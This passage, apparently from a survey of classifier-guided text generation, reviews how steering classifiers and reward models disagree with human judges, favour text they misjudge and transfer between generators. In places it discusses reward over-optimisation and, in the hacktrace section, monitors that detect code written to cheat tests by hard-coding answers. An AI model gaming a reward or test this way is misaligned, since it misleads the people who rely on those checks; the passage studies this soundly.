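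New labels can correct mistakes that all the classifiers share. Gao and colleagues consider dividing the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and training a new proxy on fresh labels before each round. They calculate that this would increase the gain in reinforcement learning by $\beta d \log k$, if the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. They did not test this prediction, and it must fail when the rounds become very short.

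Ziegler and colleagues collected new human choices while their generators were training. For 64% and 65% of the texts in two summarisation tasks, labellers preferred the resulting summaries to those from a generator trained on a fixed set of choices. On the sentiment task, the two approaches tied at 50%.

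## Whether people and other classifiers agree with the steering classifier

Unlike the reward models from Ziegler's group, most steering classifiers are not trained on labelled examples of the generator's own text. People and other classifiers may disagree with a steering classifier because the generated text differs from its training data, or because steering favours text that it misjudges. Testing the classifier on the generator's unsteered text shows the effect of the first cause alone.

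### Toxicity classifiers on GPT-3's text

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognise toxic comments from an online news platform, then tested it on text from GPT-3. They generated two sets of 1,000 texts and had annotators label a random half of each. In one set, GPT-3 continued sentences from web pages. In the other, called "personification", each prompt described a heated conversation and introduced a controversial or hateful statement by a member of some profession.

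They measured the classifier's success with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of texts labelled toxic that really are toxic) and recall $R$ (the share of toxic texts that the classifier finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

BERT's F1 was 0.54 on the web sentences and 0.16 on the personification texts. If every text it labelled toxic had been toxic, an F1 of 0.16 would mean that it missed 91% of the toxic texts.

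F1 also depends on how common toxic text is, which may differ between the sets. The classifier's loss, the average of $-\log p$ for the correct label, has a more useful reference point, because a classifier that gave every text a 50% probability of being toxic would get $\log 2$, or 0.69. BERT's loss was 0.64 on the web sentences, only slightly better than that. On the personification texts it was 0.99, much worse, because BERT was often confident and wrong.

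Perspective, the toxicity classifier behind many of the results in earlier sections, had similar trouble. Zheng and colleagues compared its labels with the annotators' using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if the two judges' labels were unrelated. For example, two judges who each label 10% of texts toxic at random will agree on 82% of the texts. If two judges who each label 10% toxic agree on 90% of the texts, kappa is 0.44. Perspective's kappa with the annotators was 0.36 on the web sentences and 0.15 on the personification texts. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the web sentences suited Perspective better because they came from pages linked on Reddit, and Perspective was designed for online forums.

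### Training a classifier to ignore misleading cues

The earlier example of a forum where toxic posts are also ungrammatical comes from the same paper, which tests it in an experiment. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-3 to add grammatical mistakes to the toxic comments in the training data, but to the harmless comments in the test data. They also flipped a quarter of the labels to make a comment's meaning a less reliable guide to its label. The resulting classifier learned to treat bad grammar as a sign of toxicity, so it classified only 6% of the test comments correctly, while random guessing would have got about half right.

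Invariant training tries to prevent this by dividing the training data into several *environments*, such as comments from different websites, and looking for a classifier that is the best possible one in each. If $R_e(\theta)$ is the loss in environment $e$ of a classifier with parameters $\theta$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \sum_e R_e(\theta) \quad \text{such that} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'} R_e(\theta') \ \text{ for every } e$$

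Suppose ungrammatical posts are usually toxic on Reddit but no more toxic than other comments on a newspaper's site. A classifier that relies on grammar will do well on Reddit and badly on the newspaper's site, so it cannot satisfy the condition. Solving this problem exactly is hard, so practical methods add a penalty to the ordinary training loss, for instance on differences in loss between environments. In the grammar experiment, with environments based on the number of mistakes, the strongest penalty raised accuracy from 6% to 16%, which is still far worse than guessing.

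Outside such experiments, nobody knows in advance which cues are misleading. Zheng and colleagues propose to find them by destroying the meaning of each comment. One version shuffles the words, and another discards the text and keeps only the information stored with it. A predictor trained on what remains should rely only on misleading cues, so comments that get similar predictions can be grouped into an environment. A weakness of shuffling is that an insult is still recognizable when the words around it move.

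The results on GPT-3's text depended on how the researchers chose the strength of the penalty. When they chose it using held-out news comments, no version of invariant training was significantly better than ordinary training. When they chose it using labelled samples of the GPT-3 text, one version was significantly better on the personification set, but none was on the web sentences. That version reduced the loss from 1.02 to 0.69, the same as a classifier that always answers 50%. Its F1 rose only from 0.14 to 0.18 and varied widely between runs. It seems to have become less overconfident without getting much better at recognising toxic text.

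The held-out comments were a poor guide because they favour a classifier that works on slightly different news comments, and GPT-3's text differed much more. In the controlled experiments, too, the best penalty depended on the size of the shift. Anyone with labelled samples from the generator could also train on them directly, which may be a better use than tuning a penalty.

### How readers and an outside classifier judged PPLM's text

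Steering can also cause disagreement because it selects text that the steering classifier scores highly, which may include text it misjudges. In PPLM's sentiment experiment, Dathathri and colleagues had human readers and a separate classifier judge whether the text had the requested sentiment. The separate classifier was trained on IMDb film reviews, a different set from the reviews used to train the steering classifier.

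| Generator | Target sentiment, according to readers | Target sentiment, according to the outside classifier | Perplexity | Human fluency mark (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base generator | 19.3% | 52.2% | 42.1 | 3.54 |
| Base generator with ranking | 41.5% | 62.2% | 44.6 | 3.65 |
| Gradient steering | 39.6% | 64.4% | 41.8 | 2.79 |
| Gradient steering with ranking | 73.7% | 78.8% | 46.6 | 3.29 |
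| CTRL | 76.7% | 96.6% | 37.4 | 3.54 |
| GPT-2 tuned by reinforcement learning (positive only) | 13.3% | 77.8% | 217.3 | 3.31 |

The gap between the classifier's figure and the readers' shrinks from 33 percentage points for the base generator to 5 for full steering, but this may be only because steering left fewer neutral texts. Unlike the classifier, readers could answer "neither". If the classifier agreed with readers about every text with a clear sentiment and split the neutral ones evenly, its figure would be the readers' figure plus half the share of neutral texts. That would fit the table if 66% of the base generator's texts and 10% of the fully steered ones were neutral.

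This explanation fails for the GPT-2 tuned by reinforcement learning. Even if every text that readers rejected had been neutral and the classifier had labelled half of them positive, its figure would have been only 57%, not 78%. The classifier must have labelled many texts positive that readers did not. The excess is smaller for CTRL, perhaps because its control codes specified one-star and five-star reviews, the kind of text most similar to the outside classifier's training data.

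The reinforcement-learning result is striking because this generator came from Ziegler's project, where readers preferred text from training on human choices to text from training with the Amazon classifier. But those readers judged continuations of fiction, while Dathathri and colleagues used prompts of a few words, such as "The potato". The perplexity of 217.3, about five times the base generator's, suggests that the model performed poorly on these prompts. Unfamiliar prompts may therefore explain as much of the disagreement as training towards a score does.

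Other differences in procedure make the readers' figures hard to compare across rows. Three readers judged each pair of texts. They compared the base generator and the PPLM variants with one another, but compared CTRL and the tuned GPT-2 only with full PPLM steering. The choice of comparison evidently affected the scores, since full steering scored 70.0% against CTRL and 84.4% against the tuned GPT-2. The tuned model also wrote only positive text, so its proper baseline is the 3.7% that the base generator scored for positive sentiment alone.

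The paper's detailed breakdown also gives 26.7% for the tuned GPT-2 instead of 13.3%, with no explanation for the discrepancy. Under either figure, readers disagreed strongly with the classifier. They found 12 or 6 of the 45 texts positive, while the classifier labelled 35 positive.

Steering also made the text less fluent. Gradient steering without ranking lowered readers' fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79, even though perplexity stayed almost the same. Ranking, which included discarding repetitive samples, recovered about two-thirds of the lost fluency.

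### When most of the remaining alarms are false

Toxicity research offers a closer look at what happens to a judge's errors as steering gets stronger. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used a DeepMind generator with 1.4 billion parameters and three ways of making it less toxic:

- They removed documents with high Perspective scores from its training data.
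- They generated up to four texts and stopped at the first that a BERT classifier rated as very unlikely to be toxic.
- They steered it with PPLM.

Without these measures, the generator produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 44% of harmless prompts and 87% of toxic ones, according to Perspective. The strongest combinations reduced these figures to 1% and 8%.

At least three people rated each of 300 continuations from each version of the generator, and their average toxicity ratings fell along with Perspective's. But after strong detoxification, raters judged most of the texts that still scored above 0.75 on Perspective to be harmless. Perspective's developers intend its scores as probabilities, so more than three-quarters of these texts should have been toxic.

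This can happen even when detoxification works well. Suppose Perspective flags 100 of a generator's texts, 80 of them toxic and 20 harmless, and steering removes 75 of the toxic texts and 5 of the harmless ones. Of the 20 flagged texts that remain, 15 are harmless, so the share of correct flags has fallen from 80% to 25%. Reducing the score further would then mostly suppress harmless text.

Many of the false alarms involved words for minorities. For the generator trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who kept reducing the score could easily end up with a generator that avoids the subject.

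Agreement among the human raters was only 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means chance. Welbl and colleagues also sampled extra texts with high toxicity scores, because steering had made these rare. This gives a good estimate of how many high-scoring texts were not toxic, but a weaker one of how much toxic text scored low. Missing toxic text is the more worrying error in a steering classifier, because steering favours texts with low scores.

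### Dialect and minority identities

The false alarms also affect which topics a steered generator can write about and which dialects it can continue. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how well detoxified versions of GPT-2 predicted harmless tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans, and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

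Dialect had an even larger effect at high steering strengths. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. This ratio rose to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's steering strength.

They also asked crowdworkers to compare continuations from plain GPT-2 with those from four detoxification methods: PPLM, GeDi, fine-tuning on harmless text, and choosing the least toxic of ten samples. All four made the text less toxic, but their continuations were worse after openings in African-American English, most of all at staying on topic. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's text for its relevance half as often after these openings as after openings in White-aligned English.

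Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so the name of a minority becomes a cue for toxicity, as bad grammar did in the forum example. All four methods used the same labelled comments and had the same problem, which supports this explanation. However, the researchers did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels, and they think the difference between news comments and tweets caused part of the general loss of quality.

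An automatic judge with the same bias can give a misleading result. Welbl and colleagues gave their generator openings from tweets in African-American English and White-aligned English. After detoxification, Perspective flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the African-American English openings and 14% of the White-aligned ones. Human raters scored toxicity at 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within the margin of error. The two measures are not identical, but the human ratings did not support Perspective's ranking.

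Perplexity on existing text can also miss this kind of damage. Suppose a filter accepts text $x$ with probability $a(x)$, which is never below $\varepsilon$. The filtered generator's probability for $x$ is $q(x) = p(x)\,a(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the overall acceptance rate. Since $Z$ cannot exceed 1, $q(x)$ is at least $\varepsilon\,p(x)$. For a text of $n$ tokens, this gives

$$-\frac{1}{n}\log q(x) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{n}\log p(x) + \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

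Welbl and colleagues prove a bound of this form and imagine a classifier that treats every mention of female actors as toxic. A filter that let through only 1% of such texts would nearly eliminate them from the output. Yet the loss on a 200-token text about an actress would rise by at most 0.023 nats per token, which raises perplexity by about 2%. A small increase in perplexity therefore does not rule out damage, though a large one, like those Xu and colleagues found, is good evidence of it.

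### Why a second classifier may repeat the first one's errors

Researchers who cannot afford human readers usually check steered text with another classifier. The check is less reliable when the two classifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose a steering classifier labels 100 texts positive, but only 60 are. If the second classifier labels 95% of those 60 and 10% of the other 40 as positive, the measured share of positive texts will be 61%, close to the true 60%. If it instead shares half of the steering classifier's 40 mistakes, the measured share will be 77%.

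Shared training data is one way this can happen. PPLM's outside classifier was trained on a different collection of reviews, but these were also film reviews. Welbl and colleagues used BERT as their filter so that Perspective would not both filter the text and evaluate it, but both models were trained on annotated online comments.

Shared pretraining is another reason classifiers may make the same errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) steered generators with reward models and scored the results with other reward models trained on the same preference data. Strong steering towards one model did not improve the score from another. A related judge can therefore detect some over-optimisation, because part of each model's error depends on random choices made during its training.

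The random choices made in pretraining matter more than those made in fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues found that steering with an ensemble of reward models worked better than steering with a single one. Ensembles worked best when their members were pretrained separately, rather than only fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained model. Even then, some exploitable errors remained because all the members made them.

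A simple model of the scores shows why adding more classifiers does not solve this. Write the score from classifier $i$ as the true quality $r^*(x)$ plus an error $b(x)$ that all the classifiers share and an error $e_i(x)$ of its own. The average of $n$ scores is

$$\bar r(x) = r^*(x) + b(x) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i(x)$$

If the classifiers' individual errors are independent, with mean zero and the same variance, averaging 16 scores reduces the typical size of these errors to a quarter. The error they share stays the same however many scores are averaged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as the ensemble grows, a steered generator likewise approaches the one that the biased average score would produce. Disagreement between related classifiers is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than agreement is evidence of success.

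### Reward models on reworded and unfamiliar answers

Newer experiments test how well scoring models perform when the wording or subject changes. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs. An *explicit* reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that turns its hidden state into a score. An *implicit* one has no such layer, and its score depends, as in DPO, on how much training has raised or lowered the generator's own probability for the text.

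In a controlled experiment, explicit and implicit models both learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, and both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models had come to prefer the wrong answers.

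Razin and colleagues trace this to how the two designs learn. Training an explicit model changes how it scores internal representations, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. Training an implicit model raises the probability of particular tokens, and this can lower the probability of other tokens that would fit in the same place. For example, making "I agree" more likely may make "Certainly" less likely, although both express agreement.

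They also trained both kinds on real preference data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The figures are the shares of pairs that the models ranked correctly:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | The same kind of chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
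| Mathematics | The same kind of mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Paraphrasing or translating the chat answers lowered the explicit models' accuracy by almost 9 percentage points, although a reader's preference should seldom change when the meaning stays the same. Implicit models were more accurate than explicit ones when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, so neither design was better in every case. After training on mathematics, both were almost perfectly accurate on familiar problems but performed at about chance level on chat and code.

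These results may also apply to some steering classifiers. GeDi and DExperts score text by comparing language model probabilities, as implicit reward models do, so they might depend more on exact wording than a classifier with its own output layer does. Razin and colleagues did not test this.

Accuracy can depend on the dataset even when the property being judged has the same name. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used three preference datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a small model on one dataset's labels, then used it to label more examples for training a larger model. On that same dataset, the larger model was on average 1.0 percentage point less accurate than a model of the same size trained on the original labels. On the other datasets, the gap was 6.4 points.

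The small model's labelling errors account for only 1.15 of those 6.4 points, so about 5.2 points would have remained if the larger model had learned from the original labels. Le and colleagues added a training penalty that keeps the model's hidden states close to their pretrained values, but this only reduced the total gap to 5.5 points.

Part of that gap may reflect differences in judgement rather than error. The datasets differ in their prompts, the style of their answers and their annotators' instructions, and the study does not separate the effects of these differences. Annotators with different instructions can reasonably disagree about which answer is more helpful, just as Amazon reviewers and readers of fiction can mean different things by "positive". In that case, training the classifier to predict the original labels more accurately would not produce agreement, and someone would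 have to decide whose judgement it should predict.

### Toxicity judges in 2026

Toxicity classifiers still disagree widely. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared four classifiers across several benchmarks and found a kappa below 0.20 for most pairs. On the DNA benchmark, Perspective and a Longformer-based classifier had a kappa of 0.002, which means they agreed almost exactly as often as expected by chance.

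The highest values were 0.384, between the Longformer classifier and one based on Llama 2, and 0.331, between Perspective and a version of RoBERTa trained to detect toxicity. The study suggests that even these may reflect similar training data or architecture rather than a common understanding of harm. It compares the classifiers only with each other, so it does not show which is closest to human judgement.

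The classifiers probably disagree partly because they are meant to detect different things. Perspective is meant to detect rude or disrespectful language that could drive people out of a discussion. Polite instructions for committing a crime may contain no such language, but a classifier for harmful answers should still reject them. A generator steered away from rudeness could therefore score well on Perspective and badly on another classifier without either classifier being wrong.

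Perspective will close after 31 December 2026, according to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* by Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed it. Jigsaw will not offer users direct help in moving to another tool. Older results will become harder to use, because researchers will no longer be able to rescore earlier methods' output with Perspective's current version, as Deng and Raffel did. They will have to rescore both old and new text with a different classifier, and because these classifiers agree so little, the choice of replacement could change which steering method appears to work best.

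## Using one classifier to steer different generators

Developers often replace their generators, and reusing an old steering classifier would save them from training a new one. How much of it they can reuse depends on what the classifier takes as input and how it learned to score unfinished text.

| What the classifier depends on | Examples | What a new generator requires |
|---|---|---|
| The generator's hidden states | PPLM, K-Steering | A classifier fitted to the new hidden states, and usually a new steering strength |
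| The generator's vocabulary | GeDi, DExperts, FUDGE, MuCoLa | Nothing if the vocabulary is the same; otherwise a retrained scorer or a way to convert between tokens |
| The generator's habits of continuation | FUDGE, CriticControl, TRACE | A scorer fitted to the new generator's endings, but no new labels |
| Finished text only | Rejection sampling, best-of-$n$ | No retraining, but a new check of the classifier's accuracy |

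A method can appear in more than one row. FUDGE's classifier, for instance, has to use the generator's tokens and predict how the text will end.

### Hidden states

A classifier that reads hidden states is the hardest to reuse, because hidden states have meaning only within the network that computed them. The 100th number in one generator's hidden-state vector has no particular relation to the 100th number in another's, and the vectors may differ in length. Liu and colleagues therefore retrained PPLM's toxicity classifier on the same labelled comments when they applied the method to a larger generator, GPT-2 Large. Retraining such a small classifier takes little compute. Krause and colleagues applied PPLM to GPT-2 XL, which is larger still, and chose a new step size for it.

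The best layers to steer can also differ between models. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) switched models' output between English and Chinese by changing their activations. This worked in four model families, but the most effective layers depended on the model and the direction of the switch. Steering worked only within a narrow band of layers in some models, and across much of the network in others.

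A classifier trained on one model's hidden states can judge text from another generator if the first model processes that text. *hacktrace* (2026) tested this with small classifiers that detect code written to cheat on its tests, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. The classifiers used hidden states from Qwen3-8B as it processed code written by Qwen3.5-4B. One classifier, with no adjustment, ranked a cheating program above an honest program for the same problem 91.7% of the time. Another did so only 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its scores had fallen to about 0.018 for cheating programs and 0.001 for honest ones, so a threshold of 0.5 would have missed almost all the cheating programs.

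The programming tasks were also new to the classifiers, so the change of generator may not explain the whole difference. The cheating and honest programs came largely from differently trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B, so the successful classifier may have partly detected the version instead of the cheating. Even a reliable classifier of this kind could only select among finished programs. Its gradients are with respect to Qwen3-8B's hidden states, so PPLM could not use them to steer Qwen3.5-4B.

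### Vocabulary

GeDi and DExperts combine the predictions of several models token by token, which requires all the models to have the same vocabulary. GPT-3 used GPT-2's vocabulary, so small models based on GPT-2 could steer it without any conversion.

Krause and colleagues used a GeDi scorer with 345 million parameters to steer davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. On their 100 toxicity prompts, readers judged 57% of davinci's continuations toxic without steering and 21% with it. Average fluency fell only from 4.32 to 4.23 out of 5. The same scorer reduced the toxic share for GPT-2 XL from 60% to 27%. In these comparisons, both generators always chose the most likely token.

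Liu and colleagues used DExperts to steer Ada, a smaller GPT-3 model. OpenAI's interface gave them log-probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step instead of the usual full vocabulary, so they reweighted those and ignored the rest. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 51.5% to 11.1%, slightly below the 12.8% that DExperts had reached on GPT-2 Large.

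The davinci experiment shows that a small scorer can steer a much larger generator. Neither experiment is strong evidence about unrelated generators, because OpenAI built GPT-2 and GPT-3 to similar designs.

A scorer can misjudge partial words when its vocabulary differs from the generator's. Suppose the scorer's vocabulary contains "wonderful" as one token, while a new generator writes it as "wonder" followed by "ful". After the generator writes "wonder", the scorer has to judge "The soup was wonder", a fragment that was rare in its training data. It may give "wonder" a poor score and so prevent the generator from completing "wonderful".

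BEAMR scores short phrases as ordinary text, so Landsman and colleagues could pair existing classifiers with both GPT-2 Large and a Spanish-to-English translation model. For the translations, they reused FUDGE's formality classifier, and BEAMR's output was more accurate and more formal than FUDGE's.

Another solution is to use character positions to place a score at a particular point in the text. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) gives each sentence its own reward. Counting tokens can put that reward in the wrong place, because a tokeniser may merge characters across a sentence boundary, for instance by turning several spaces into one token. The method instead records which characters each token covers and gives the reward to the token at the boundary.

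Gradient methods need the classifier to have a matching vector for each of the generator's tokens, and often it doesn't. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) steers diffusion language models with gradients from reward models. Many reward models are based on Qwen3 and Llama 3, whose vocabularies lack between 45% and 55% of the tokens used by one generator, LLaDA. The method replaces the missing vectors with zeros. Gradient steering still beat best-of-$n$, which avoids the mismatch by converting each text to characters and tokenising it again. The mismatch may matter less than the percentages suggest, because common words are probably more likely than rare fragments to appear in both vocabularies.

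MuCoLa's solution was to retrain the classifier with the generator's embedding table, and each new vocabulary would require the same work again.

### Habits of continuation

A scorer for unfinished text may not transfer between generators, even with a perfect text classifier and an identical vocabulary, because the expected score of an opening depends on how the generator would continue it. In the earlier example, "The soup was" can end only in "wonderful" (0.95) or "awful" (0.05). If generator A writes "wonderful" 70% of the time and generator B 30%, the opening's expected score is $V_A = 0.68$ for A and $V_B = 0.32$ for B.

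A scorer that has learned the right value for A is wrong for B, although the classifier has made no mistake about either sentence. The size of the error depends on how often each generator's endings are positive. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are those shares, then

$$V_A - V_B = (0.95 - 0.05)(f_A - f_B)$$

which is $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$ here. Two generators with very different wording can therefore share a scorer if their endings are positive equally often after each opening.

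Suppose B can also write "The soup is made with leeks", which scores 0.50, and that without steering it chooses "was" and "is" equally often. Bayes' rule lowers the probability of "was" to 39% with the correct value of 0.32, but raises it to 58% with the incorrect value borrowed from A. If steering stopped after this word, B's sentences would score 0.40 on average, slightly below the 0.41 they would score without steering.

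Steering normally continues at the next word, though, when the classifier can score the whole sentence. That score doesn't depend on either generator's tendencies. Applying Bayes' rule then raises B's probability of "wonderful" after "was" from 30% to 89%. Later tokens can partly correct for a badly scored opening, as long as the generator still has a good way to continue.

Retraining a scorer for a new generator takes computation but no new labels. CriticControl, for example, would have the new generator write texts, score them with the existing text classifier and train a new critic on the results. TRACE would need a new hidden Markov model of the generator, but could keep the weights fitted for each attribute if the vocabulary stayed the same. The scorers for GeDi and RAD learned from how the texts in labelled datasets ended, so they never exactly matched any generator they steered. Changing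 the generator could make their errors larger or smaller.

An ordinary reward model is not a reliable scorer of unfinished text. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) shows that when current reward models guide generation one step at a time, they give their highest scores to extensions that are not the best available. The paper instead proposes a reward model trained specifically to choose the next token.

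*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) tested whether a scorer needs retraining for a new generator. The paper trained a scorer for unfinished text with PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and then used it unchanged with larger PaLM 2 models. The scorer still lengthened the answers of PaLM 2-S and improved the dialogue of PaLM 2-XS. The paper also applied it to a generator that had already been trained with DPO. Differences in how models continue a text may therefore do little harm within one model family. Models from different developers could differ more, and the experiment did not test them.

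### Finished text

A classifier for finished text requires the least from the generator. Best-of-$n$ needs only texts to score. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a more elaborate method that aims at the KL-regularised target $q^*$. It samples answers and alternative endings from an unmodified generator and scores complete answers with a reward model. Neither method needs the generator's parameters or hidden states.

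The same classifier can also supply rewards for training, but the generator seems to matter more in that role. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models in both training and best-of-$n$ selection with one generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT. For best-of-$n$, the generator wrote 16 answers to each prompt and each of 113 reward models chose one. Reward models that scored higher on the paper's benchmark of answer quality also tended to choose better answers, with a correlation of 0.87.

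PPO training with 17 of the reward models gave a different result. The generator averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models built from the same starting model as the generator brought it to about the DPO level, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. But reward models built from a different starting model often failed to improve the generator, even when they were among the best on the benchmark. A weaker KL penalty did not remove the difference.

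Some of these unsuitable reward models were based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares its pretrained base model with the generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, so a different base model cannot explain their failures. Differences in vocabulary cannot explain the failures either, because Malik and colleagues left out reward models with other tokenisers, which they considered "complicated to implement" with PPO. Best-of-16 selection may have been too mild to expose the same weaknesses, since it produces a KL divergence of at most 1.84 nats from the original generator, and PPO can produce a much larger one. The experiment changed the reward model and kept the generator fixed, so it does not show how one reward model would perform with two generators.

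Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, came closer to that comparison. They used four public reward models to train generators from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, and treated the scores of a separate reward model as the true measure of quality. The reward model that produced the largest improvement on that measure differed between generators. Some pairings, such as a Gemma-based reward model with a Pythia generator, had different vocabularies, so this obstacle is avoidable in training.

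Their explanation is that reinforcement learning needs differences in score among the texts that a generator actually writes. They prove that the training time $t$ needed for a given improvement satisfies

$$t \ge C\,\big(\text{average variance of the reward}\big)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is over the untrained generator's answers to each prompt and $C$ depends on the generator and the training settings. For generator B in the soup example, the variance after "The soup was" is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.9^2$, or 0.17. If a third generator wrote "wonderful" only once in a thousand attempts, the variance would be about 0.0008, and the minimum training time would be six times as long with the same $C$. The classifier would be equally accurate in both cases.

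Reward models can nevertheless be useful outside the family in which they were developed. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, repeatedly improved a generator, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a reward model together. They first trained the generator with the reward model's scores. They then trained the reward model to prefer the generator's new answers to its old ones, after discarding pairs that the reward model confidently ranked the other way. To test transfer, they used the resulting reward models in one round of DPO on a different generator, Mistral-7B-Instruct. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of a reference model on 805 instructions:

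| Reward model used to train Mistral | Win rate adjusted for length | Unadjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 15.8% |
| Original | 42.0% | 42.8% |
| After one iteration with Llama | 45.5% | 45.0% |
| After two iterations with Llama | 46.8% | 51.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the original reward model, which raised the adjusted win rate by 22.6 points. The refinement with Llama added at most another 4.8 points, so what the reward model had learned from Llama's answers was also useful for Mistral's. This result seems to conflict with the failures Malik and colleagues observed, but a single round of DPO may exploit a reward model's errors less than PPO does. The result also relies on GPT-4's judgement, without human readers.

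### Whether a safe strength stays safe

The successful transfers above show that a classifier can work with a new generator. A developer also needs to know whether a steering strength that was safe for the old generator is safe for the new one.

Gao and colleagues found encouraging evidence that one reward model can steer generators of different sizes. They used the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model to steer GPT-3 generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger generator started with a higher gold score and gained less from steering, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

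The larger generator did not find the proxy's errors sooner, despite being more capable. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may only be a more accurate model of the human demonstrations used to fine-tune both generators. If so, both would start from similar distributions, and steering would lead them to similar errors. The experiment compared only two sizes from one family, so it supports reusing a KL limit between closely related generators but is weak evidence for anything broader.

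RAD provides a comparison across families. Deng and Raffel used the same scorer, based on GPT-2 Small, to steer GPT-2 Large and four sizes of Meta's LLaMA. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation at different steering strengths:

| Generator | Unsteered | $\lambda = 50$ | $\lambda = 100$ | $\lambda = 200$ | $\lambda = 500$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 25.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% | Not tested |
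| LLaMA 7B | 21.2% | 9.7% | 7.2% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20.4% | 10.3% | 7.3% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| LLaMA 33B | 21.0% | 10.9% | 7.6% | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| LLaMA 65B | 21.5% | 10.8% | 8.1% | 5.5% | 1.9% |

The results for LLaMA hardly change as the generator becomes nine times larger, but switching from GPT-2 to LLaMA makes a much bigger difference. LLaMA needs about ten times the strength to match GPT-2 Large's result at $\lambda = 50$, and its text is less fluent and less varied. Perplexity is 13.1 for GPT-2 Large at that strength but between 28.6 and 30.0 for the LLaMA models at $\lambda = 500$. The distinct-2 score is 0.81 for GPT-2 Large and no more than 0.70 for LLaMA. The scorer transferred in that it reduced toxicity in every generator, but the balance between toxicity and fluency differed between GPT-2 and LLaMA.

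Deng and Raffel suspect that the different tokenisers are the cause, because GPT-2 Small shares its vocabulary with GPT-2 Large but not with LLaMA. They recommend using a small model from the generator's own family as the scorer. The way LLaMA tends to continue text may also be a cause, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Testing a second scorer, trained on the same comments but with LLaMA's vocabulary, would help to separate them.

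These results do not contradict those of Gao and colleagues. The same $\lambda$ can produce different KL divergences in different generators, and Deng and Raffel did not measure the divergence. A limit on the divergence, in nats, might therefore transfer between generators even when a value of $\lambda$ does not.

### Whether the same texts fool the classifier

A classifier that scores finished text gives a text the same score whichever generator wrote it. It therefore misjudges the same texts when the generator changes, but the new generator may produce those texts more often or less often.

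In the invented gibberish example, the gibberish scored 4.6 points higher in log odds than the strongly positive text but was 6.9 nats less probable under the generator, so steering made it the more likely of the two when $\beta$ fell below $4.6/6.9$, or about 0.67. If a better generator writes the same gibberish 10,000 times less often, the gap grows by 9.2 nats and the threshold falls to $4.6/16.1$, or about 0.29. The better generator can therefore be steered more strongly, but it still fails in the same way once $\beta$ is low enough.

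This advantage may not extend to fluent failures. A more capable generator is probably no less likely to write about weddings or flatter its users, and may do either more convincingly. Its text could therefore pass a perplexity check while still exploiting the classifier's other errors just as easily.

Some indirect evidence suggests that problems recur across generators. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, one inaccurate reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, produced the largest rise in its own score with every generator, but not the highest true reward. Krause and colleagues chose their 100 toxicity prompts because GPT-2 XL often responded to them with toxic text, and GPT-3 did so almost as often. The toxicity result concerns unsteered text, but it suggests that the two generators had similar weaknesses.

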